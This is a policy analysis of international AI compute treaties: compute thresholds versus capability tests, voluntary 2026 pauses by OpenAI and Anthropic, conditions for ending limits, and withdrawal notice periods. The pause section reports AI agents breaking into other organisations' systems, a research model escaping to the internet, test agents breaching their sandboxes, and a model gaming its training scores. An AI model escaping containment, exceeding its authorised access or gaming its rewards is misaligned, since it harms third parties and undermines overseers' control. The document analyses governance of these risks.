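If a more efficient developer reached the same hacking ability with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, Miotti's moratorium would not apply. The government might still invoke the treaty's ban on "highly dangerous" systems, but that would require a judgment of risk, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. The conditional treaty would do worse, because its audits would not cover a model that small. Coordinated pausing would trigger a pause if the auditor happened to test the model.

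### Choosing between a line and a judgment

The best argument for a compute threshold is that the parties can check it by counting chips and running time, without agreeing on what the model might do. They can also stop a run before it produces anything dangerous. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer a threshold to testing for these reasons, and because a test for known dangers cannot reveal unknown ones.

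Choosing a threshold is still close to guesswork. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The MIRI team would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities but settled for compute. Thresholds also become less effective over time, partly because computing capacity keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this growth during a pause between two rival countries. A secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier, which the pause holds fixed, so the other country has less time to respond. In one example, the two can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9. A yearly conference that adjusted the threshold but ignored the growing stock of chips would miss this shrinking response time.

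Tests are more precise than thresholds because they can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size, but they are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a question can alter the results considerably, and that Britain's own institute says tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti, who uses "fail" to mean that a model could not do the dangerous task, the opposite of its meaning here. He argues that such a model is probably safe, but that one that can do the task is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping an amateur build a weapon. He recommends tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs could build a weapon with the model's help. Such a trial takes time and would be hard to fit into an 87-day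 run.

A more serious objection to relying on tests alone is that a model can fail only after it has acquired a dangerous ability, and by then somebody could steal it. *The Closing Window* warns that once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips. Developers also have a reason to test late or gently if they expect a bad result to set them back by months.

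Most proposals since 2023 have mixed the two triggers. PauseAI (2024), an activist group, would restrict any model that passes 10^25 FLOP, has more than 10^12 parameters or is likely to outperform GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Expected performance is the hardest of these to enforce, since nobody can measure a model that does not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues keep compute as the only trigger but would lower the threshold when tests show that a new model matches the previous best with less compute. These tests only have to compare general ability, which is much easier than proving that a model is safe.

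For a treaty between rivals, the safest way to combine a compute limit with safety tests would be to stop any run that fails a test, even below the limit, and to prohibit runs above the limit whatever the tests show. A faulty test could then delay useful work, but it could not lead to a dangerous system being trained above the limit. The drawback is that no test result could raise the limit, so the parties would need another way to decide when to end it.

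## What AI companies paused in 2026, and what they left running

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, both paused work in 2026 after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The pauses were voluntary, and each company decided what to stop and when to resume. They paused some stages of training, some safety tests and some internal uses of models, and Anthropic postponed a training run that had not begun. Neither company announced a halt to all its AI training.

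### OpenAI, July to October

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. (Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools.) OpenAI described its response on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". This pause seems to have been over by the time OpenAI announced it, so outsiders could not ask for proof while it lasted.

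The phrase "intended for deployment" did not cover models that OpenAI trained only for research, and a research model caused the incident that led OpenAI to pause again in September. If a treaty used the same phrase, a developer could keep training by declaring that it had not yet decided whether to release the model.

OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not prevent the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI had built that model with more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).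 OpenAI called the held run "planned" in August but wrote in September of having "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether training had begun before the hold. A treaty would need to distinguish between pausing a run and delaying its start, because a paused run leaves a partly trained model that somebody could steal.

A hold on one run also leaves its chips free for other work. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued in August. 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, running at 40 percent of peak, perform about 4.8 × 10^25 operations in two weeks. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could complete four permitted runs in that time while its largest run was paused, and an inspector who monitored only the site's power use would not detect the pause.

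OpenAI also decided on 7 August that Astra might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. Much of the work on Astra then stopped until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, and safety research moved first. That order makes sense, but under a treaty a developer would have a strong reason to label its most valuable experiments as safety research.

OpenAI adopted a rule for new emergencies. If its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune described the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, people have to carry it out. The rule therefore covers inconclusive cases, which the conditional treaty discussed above leaves open.

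On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. (Inference means running a trained model.) Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It would not resume training the model involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a looser condition, that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders could not check the company's confidence, though they could at least try to check whether it had closed a gap.

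The wording of the September pause has two possible meanings. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. If it also applies to training, OpenAI could continue *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a fixed body of data without using tools. Headlines reported a pause in training without this distinction. But OpenAI later said it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). This suggests that the pause never covered pre-training or customers' use of the models.

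The length of OpenAI's pause is uncertain. OpenAI counted 11 days from 20 September, when it stopped a single run. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, and if that pause began only then, it lasted about six days.

To decide whether it could resume training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their sealed environments. In some cases they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

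### Anthropic, from security tests to pre-training

Anthropic's Claude models entered real computer systems without permission during security tests run by outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It restarted the outside tests with new practices. By default, testers must use a sealed environment without internet access, and they must tell the model which targets are permitted and end any run that goes beyond them.

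A pause in testing complicates the draft treaties that rely on tests to decide whether training may continue. Some of Anthropic's training apparently continued during the pause, so the company was developing models with less outside evidence about their hacking ability.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of automatically scored tasks on which a model practises. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August with a new detector for escape attempts. Some environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending a better detector.

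Anthropic had used a similar review in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. But Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Such mistakes are the main weakness of letting a developer certify its own restart, even if its staff are trying to be careful.

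In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its scoring. It went back to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. If Anthropic had only paused training, the model would still have had the behaviour when training resumed. A pause order under a treaty could also require a developer to return to an earlier copy, though inspectors would struggle to confirm that the developer had deleted the later one.

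On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym (2026)) quotes him as saying that the delay would last six weeks or more and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve the model's alignment. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

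UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expected it to offset part of the delay. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the earlier illustration, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 11 percent less compute for the same result. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November but held back the general release of some newer ones.

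Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, safety and security work are exempt. He wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The wait is meant to stop a new model from immediately helping to build its successor.

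### Who could tell that anything had stopped?

| Pause | Stopped | Continued | Duration | Condition for resuming | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Customer services; models outside that description | Two weeks | More secure environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, largest run | One large reinforcement learning run for future Astra versions | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Until 28 August; no start date given | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
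| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Apparently customer use, and perhaps pre-training | 6 to 11 days | Gap closed, more red-teaming | OpenAI, using its own agents |
| Anthropic, evaluations | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; its own tests briefly | Other work on the models | Over by 31 August | New containment and monitoring practices | Anthropic and its testers |
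| Anthropic, training environments | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other reinforcement learning | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | New detector, or a manual review | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, next model | The start of pre-training | Smaller-scale research; some product releases | At least six weeks, from November | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | Anthropic |

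No outside body had to approve the end of any of these pauses. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, but neither company has described METR as having a say in when a pause ends. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak, and doubted that voluntary safeguards would work without government oversight.

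Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see when training starts. The writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, because in October the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. A company can be sued for a false statement in such a filing. Securities law can help check whether a company lied to investors, but it would not show a foreign government whether the chips were training a model.

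Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They could confirm that a training run had stopped, which is often impossible to tell from power records. Under a treaty, the other parties would need to choose the evaluators or at least accept them, since the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an evaluator hired by an American company.

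### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules for developing dangerous models, used to require a pause in training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

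Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one developer paused alone to put safety measures in place, competitors with weaker safeguards could move ahead and end up building the most capable systems. This is a strong argument for a company that cannot bind its rivals. A promise that the company expected to break under competition would also mislead governments that relied on it.

As a treaty provision, the new policy would be an exit clause that a rival could trigger without doing anything wrong. The naval escalator clauses required somebody to build warships, but here a competitor only has to be close behind. If two companies adopted the same policy, at most one could have a significant lead, so the other would be free to continue, and if they were level, neither would have to pause. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy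 would therefore constrain companies least when the race was closest, and each company would judge its own lead.

If applied to the United States and China, the same rule would bind only the country in the lead and release it as the other caught up. A treaty can better meet Anthropic's objection by requiring both countries to pause. Either would then need a release only if the other failed to comply or someone outside the treaty moved ahead.

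In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. All the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company gave few details and cited agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The INF Treaty is the obvious example. The United States and Russia had both stopped observing it months before it ended in August 2019.

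Critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Tech Trenches called a promise that depends on every rival "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This criticism is fair if the promise rests on goodwill. But arms treaties also make each party's duties depend on the others', and states have kept many of them for decades with the help of inspectors. Anthropic later paused work in August and November without waiting for its rivals, on terms it chose itself.

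The larger disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Amodei favours slowing AI development down. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. If Lifland is right about the time required, pauses of two or six weeks can improve a company's security but cannot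 replace an agreement with China.

### What a treaty definition must settle

A treaty that required a "training pause" without listing activities would let each government choose among the meanings in the table above. At a minimum, it would have to deal with six activities:

| Activity | What the companies did in 2026 | What the treaty must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Anthropic postponed one run | Does a pause stop runs under way, or only new ones? |
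| Reinforcement learning | Both companies paused parts of it | Does it cover all such training, or only certain models and tasks? |
| Fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model for a task or behaviour) | Neither set a separate rule in its August statements | May developers keep training a model to make it safer? |
| Evaluation | Both paused some tests | Which tests may continue, and under whose supervision? |
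| Internal use | OpenAI restricted tool use; Anthropic adopted the 14-day rule | May staff use a paused model to help build the next one? |
| Data-centre construction | Neither mentioned it in its August statements | May parties add chips during the pause? |

A complete ban on evaluation would make many pauses impossible to end. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation and tool use, yet OpenAI ended it by having agents attack its systems. Either the testing agents used weaker models or the pause had an exception for red-teaming. A treaty should state such an exception and require tests to be run in sealed facilities, since several of the 2026 incidents occurred during tests.

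Fine-tuning for safety creates a similar difficulty because developers use the same methods to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to make it better at programming. The parties could allow a small amount of compute for safety training during a pause and let inspectors examine the data and scoring rules. Without that allowance, a developer might understand the fault that caused the pause but have no legal way to fix it.

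Internal use is the hardest of the six to supervise from outside, because a model that writes research code runs on the same chips as one that answers customers. A compute limit alone would not restrict it. If the parties fear that AI will speed up its own development, they will need access to companies' internal records as well as a count of their chips.

Construction is much easier to see, but leaving it out of a short pause could cancel the pause's effect. If a developer postpones a 90-day training run by 45 days and doubles its chips in the meantime, the run takes only 45 days and finishes on the original date.

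## Deciding when the limits end: Finke's proposal

OpenAI and Anthropic ended their pauses when they were satisfied with their own repairs. States that limit each other's training would need a rule that all of them accept, and most drafts barely specify one. Miotti's agency would wait for "compelling evidence" of safety, and MIRI's conditions for lifting the limits are only suggestions. In a July 2026 paper on this problem, Lennart Finke compares seven ways of ending a compute limit and recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely go further.

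Finke assumes that the agreement caps training compute, that its parties are the NATO states and China, and that none of them has the technical means to halt training in another. The agreement would then bind the two leading AI powers but not Russia, India, Japan or South Korea, so the parties would have some reason to worry about outsiders.

A compute cap needs an end condition because compute is only a stand-in for danger, and limiting it also stops large models that would have been harmless. Finke thinks a direct ban on dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, would need no end condition because it would never cover anything safe. But nobody has yet defined such abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around, so he prefers a limit that inspectors can check, combined with a condition for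 relaxing it.

### Seven kinds of condition

Finke judges each kind of condition by four criteria, with accuracy first and precedent last. Accuracy is how closely the condition matches the point when it becomes safe to go on. Verifiability is whether the parties can tell that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps to make its own decisions, and precedent is whether earlier agreements used similar conditions. The table lists the most accurate conditions first.

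| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| None (the limits have no end) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
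| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one author's qualitative judgement, and several of them are open to argument.

An agreement with no relaxation condition is right while the danger lasts but too strict afterwards, which fits a medium grade for accuracy. It scores low on sovereignty because no state can regain its freedom without the others' consent. A *fixed time limit* does worse on accuracy because the date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. But it is easy to tell when the limit expires, and negotiators are used to such limits. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, was to last fifteen years, with five-year extensions.

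*Extraordinary events* clauses score badly on the two leading criteria because each state decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough. Their medium grade for precedent is surprisingly low, since six of the treaties Finke surveys contain such a clause. Perhaps he lowered it because disputes followed the clauses' use. Unlike the other six conditions, this one releases one state and leaves the limit in place for everyone else.

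The limit could instead rise after a period *without AI-related incidents*. Finke cites a count of 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so the parties would have to define how few or how minor the incidents must be. He thinks existing liability systems could measure the damage, but admits that it may be unclear whether to blame the AI system, its user or its maker. A verifiability rating of "high" seems generous given these ambiguities. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. Finke's main objection is that a period without incidents under the limits is weak evidence about what would happen without them.

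A *global AI development project* would replace the race between companies with one effort, whose members could decide together how much to spend on safety. Everyone else would stay under the cap. The parties could easily verify that such a project existed, but they would still have to decide when it could train larger models, which is the question the condition was meant to settle. Finke also sees a political difficulty, since a state whose membership was required to end the agreement could keep the limits in force by staying out of the project.

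*Progress in preparedness* gets the only high grade for accuracy, because it asks about safety directly. Finke sketches several versions:

- Developers build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety that can deliver a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. Many developers treat this as impossible.
- A capable model produces no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time.
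- Researchers can explain a capable model's output completely in terms of concepts that people understand.
- Every party submits a plan for dealing with advanced AI at home and abroad.

The attack test shows how hard it is to choose a passing mark. Finke describes tests from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers in ten test cases. No one succeeded in all ten, so the system would have passed if that had been the condition. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several testers succeeded in all ten within five days.

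The plans have the opposite weakness, because a government could submit one without being prepared for anything. Even so, many governments might not submit one. Under the Paris climate agreement, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new emission targets by September 2025, seven months after they were due.

All the technical versions share a problem that Finke's grade does not reflect. While the cap holds, researchers can test only models trained below it, but relaxing it would permit larger ones. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, when people might be unable to recover from a failure. If so, the parties could learn little about a larger model from one that passed every test under the cap. Raising the limit in small steps would narrow the gap between the models tested and those newly permitted, but the parties would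 still be partly guessing at each step.

The last option is to *specify the conditions later*. Finke adapts it from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (not to be confused with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). Its members were not yet sure which measures they needed, so they mainly promised to do research. Two years later they agreed on binding restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI progresses much faster than ozone depletion. The restrictions would apply from the start, and the parties would postpone only the conditions for lifting them. This would also let them see how the limits affected safety research before deciding what to require of it.

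### Five years, then agreement or expiry

Finke's recommendation combines three of these devices, and works as follows:

1. The compute limit applies for five years, and the parties set up a new organisation during that time.
2. The organisation proposes relaxation conditions. They must cover preparedness for AI that escapes human control, for catastrophic misuse and for catastrophic changes in society.
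3. The parties accept or reject the proposal. If they accept it, the organisation determines when the conditions are satisfied.
4. If they cannot agree after five years, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years, or terminate it.
5. A party may withdraw over extraordinary events on four months' notice.

The fixed term and the withdrawal right received low grades for accuracy. There was no grade for specifying the conditions later, because the accuracy of that option depends on what the organisation eventually writes. How well the recommendation works therefore depends on the second and third steps, where governments are most likely to fail.

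Extending the limits also requires agreement, so if the parties are deadlocked, the limits expire after five years. A government that wanted to train freely could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension, without having to claim an extraordinary event. If the parties had to be unanimous, all 33 governments (the 32 NATO members and China) would have that power. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group might be enough, but any such group would surely include the United States and China, which have the most to gain from training without limits.

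Some governments will be more worried about AI than others, so Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions to keep them from being too lax or too strict. But the deadline would give the less worried governments more bargaining power in the fifth year. A government that finds the proposed conditions too strict can wait for the agreement to expire, while one that finds them too lax has to accept them or lose the limit altogether.

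The NPT handled this decision differently. Article X.2 required a conference after 25 years to choose, by majority, between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods (UNODA). Ending it was not an option. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. A compute agreement could similarly let its members choose, after five years, between another fixed term and a limit that lasts until the conditions are met.

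The ban on mining in Antarctica goes further. It belongs to an environmental protocol that governments adopted in 1991, after Australia and France turned against a 1988 convention that assumed mining might be acceptable. Under Article 25 of the protocol, reproduced in Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, the ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force. That regime must include "an agreed means for determining" whether mining would be acceptable. Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* says the common belief that the ban expires after fifty years is wrong. From 2048, any of the states that manage Antarctica may ask for a review conference. Mining stays prohibited if no state asks for one or if the conference fails.

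Any party may leave the protocol on two years' notice if a review conference adopts an amendment that has not entered into force three years later. A state that wanted to mine could therefore leave if others agreed to a change but failed to ratify it. But it would have to wait until at least 2053, and would first need enough support to get the amendment adopted.

A compute limit with this default would end only when the parties had put something in its place, which is much safer if the main fear is losing control of AI. It would also be harder to get the parties to sign. No company was mining in Antarctica in 1991, so the ban cost little, whereas a training cap would hurt some of the world's most valuable companies from the first day. Finke's expiry date may be necessary to get any agreement, which is a respectable argument for it, but the parties would have no assurance that the limits would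 continue after five years.

### The day after expiry

Developers would almost certainly prepare for a known end date, as the naval powers did when they designed battleships before their limits expired. Under a cap on training runs, a company could still buy chips, use them to serve customers until the cap ends, and improve its algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every twelve months, each operation becomes 32 times as effective over five years, or about 180 times if the halving takes eight months.

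Existing hardware could already support a huge first run after the limits end. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres using satellite images and public records, estimates in *Colossus 2* that the Memphis site of that name holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak, they would pass the limit of 10^25 FLOP in about six hours. A 90-day run that started when the agreement expired would reach about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 350 times the limit. If algorithms had become 32 times as efficient since the agreement was signed, the resulting model would match one trained on the day of signing with roughly 11,000 times the limit.

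So a limit that expires all at once could produce a larger jump in ability than the parties would have seen in any single year without it. Safety researchers would have had five extra years, which may well outweigh the harm from the jump. But they would have spent those years studying much weaker systems than the one they then had to make safe. Companies that had bought chips for the expiry date would also press their governments not to extend the limit.

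### Where the four months come from

Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because a state outside the agreement might have a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The notice period has to be short enough for a party to respond in time, and a large AI data centre can be built in about four months at the fastest. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said the company's Colossus site in Memphis took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune (2024)). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and estimates that 100,000 H100s were in place by 2 September, 131 days later.

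Suppose an outsider repeats this schedule, and a party to the agreement gives notice on the day construction starts. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus already had 25,000 H100s by day 109. Running at 40 percent of peak, those chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days, passing that total around day 121. Four months' notice would release the party on day 122, so the notice period would be just about right if the party recognised the project at once.

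It would be very unlikely to do so. The first visible sign of Colossus was a new road beside a former Electrolux factory. According to *Fortune*, xAI chose the site only in June, so a foreign government that learned of the choice that month would have had at most about three months' warning. A party that waited for proof would still be bound by the limit when the outsider's training run finished.

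Most data centres take much longer to build. An industry analysis cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* put the build time for training clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI at around 15 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the largest sites take one to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, where work began in February 2025. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that the site passed a gigawatt between April and June 2026, after 13 to 16 months.

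Colossus was also small by later standards. Its 100,000 chips needed 139 megawatts, about a seventh of what the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* could draw that November. The four-month figure still matters, because a cap would hold the parties' models at a level that a small site could soon exceed. But an outsider who built at this speed would overtake the treaty's limit, not the best AI that an unrestricted industry could have produced.

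Four months is too short for the parties that stay. They might need new data centres to keep up with the departing state, and Epoch AI allows 150 days just to fit out and connect a building whose roof is already finished. No single period would let a threatened state leave quickly and also give the others time to respond. Finke favoured the departing state, which follows from his reason for including the clause.

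Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That example does not support him, because any party could end the treaty on two years' notice. He also misstates the treaty's length and gives the NPT's notice period as six months, when it is three months. His proposal would therefore give slightly more warning than the NPT, not less.

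### Who would declare AI safe?

Finke leaves open who would appoint the new organisation's experts. If governments chose them, each side could send people who would defend its position. Many of the leading experts on the most advanced models work for companies that would profit from a higher limit. Finke encourages those companies to turn their existing rules for releasing models into conditions for relaxing the limit. The companies' experience would be useful, but they wrote those rules for themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

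The appointments matter because the organisation would propose the conditions, which the parties would have to approve, and then determine whether developers had met them. The more loosely the conditions were worded, the more the parties would leave to the experts. Climate negotiators keep these roles apart. Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, and no country's emission target changes automatically when a report appears.

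Scher and colleagues doubt that any such body could do the work at present. They write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Honest experts might therefore have to answer "not yet" for many years. If the agreement continued by default, the limits would stay in place during that time. Under Finke's proposal, the same answer could contribute to ending the limits if the experts still had no credible conditions to propose after five years.

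The best-known public demand for a limit has the safer default, which is that the limit continues. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably". Its early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute's list of open letters later showed more than 134,000 signatures.

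Both conditions are minimums, since the statement says "not lifted before" and governments could therefore keep the prohibition even after both were met. The first condition also requires a consensus that developers *will* build superintelligence safely. That is a prediction about particular developers, and it is harder to support than a finding that a safe method exists.

The statement does not specify who would certify that either condition has been met, though it may be unfair to expect that of a single sentence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* that the statement is meant to make widely shared opposition visible, and that this does not require a concrete policy. A treaty that borrowed the statement's wording would still need a procedure for certifying the conditions.

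To certify a scientific consensus, negotiators would have to decide whose opinions count and how many must agree. A survey is the obvious method. In one from 2023, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most put the risk lower, but few governments would accept that majority as a consensus on safety, and the statement sets no threshold for one. Finke proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising remedies. He expects contradictory answers for now but hopes that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent.

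Survey results would also change once a treaty depended on them. Companies could hire researchers or fund departments whose answers they liked, and governments could pressure their own scientists. A panel that had to publish its evidence and its members' dissents would be harder to influence than an anonymous poll, although it would bring back the dispute over appointments.

Public support is easier to measure in some countries than in others. A poll quoted by a reader of *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post, found 64 percent against developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5 percent in favour of fast, unregulated development. This shows support for a limit but not what would persuade the 64 percent to lift it, because most people would have to rely on somebody else's judgement of the proof. In China, neither the government's critics nor foreign pollsters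 could ask the question freely, so the other parties to an agreement would have little reason to trust the result.

Governments could use ratification as a substitute. If raising the limit required an amendment that each party had to ratify under its own constitution, legislatures would have to vote on it in public, at least in the democracies. This would give a definite answer on a definite date, which no poll can do. But it would measure the consent of governments and legislatures more than that of the public, and a single legislature could delay the increase for years.

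## Notice periods and enforcement while the chips remain

Under any rule for ending the limits jointly, one party may still leave earlier on its own, and the others then have the notice period to react. A state that left the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty still needed years to build battleships, but a state that leaves a compute agreement may already have all the chips it needs installed and running commercial services.

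### How negotiators have set notice periods

A notice period protects the states that stay. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger describe a withdrawal clause as insurance for each member in case the others leave or conditions change. They describe a long notice period as a guard against sudden opportunism (*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, 2020).

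*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), the standard study, compares the exit terms of 86 international agreements, 24 of them environmental, with the problem each agreement had to solve. It defines an enforcement problem as one where members gain by breaking the agreement while the others comply. Agreements with such problems tended to have longer notice periods. Finke places his proposed four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of the same 86 agreements, so roughly seven in ten required longer notice.

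Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports a finding from Koremenos's later book that treaties more often have a long *waiting period*, an initial stretch during which nobody may give notice, when the worry is that a government will be tempted to go back on its word later. Under the Paris climate agreement, no member could give notice in the first three years, and an exit takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020. Huikuri (2023) notes that the United States was outside for just 107 days before his successor rejoined. The delay used up most of the term of the government that wanted to leave. It did less to protect the climate, since Trump had said on the day of the announcement that the country would stop carrying out the agreement. When he gave notice again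 in January 2025, the waiting period was over, so the exit took one year.

A compute limit has a severe enforcement problem, so the pattern suggests a long notice period. Arms treaties have the same problem, yet many of them give less notice than the typical agreement in the sample:

| Notice | Treaties, with year of signature |
|---|---|
| Three months or 90 days | Partial Test Ban (1963), NPT (1968), Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), New START (2010) |
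| 150 days | CFE (1990) |
| Six months | ABM (1972), INF (1987), START I (1991), Open Skies (1992), Ottawa Convention (1997) |
| One year | Outer Space Treaty (1967), Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) |
| Two years | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) |

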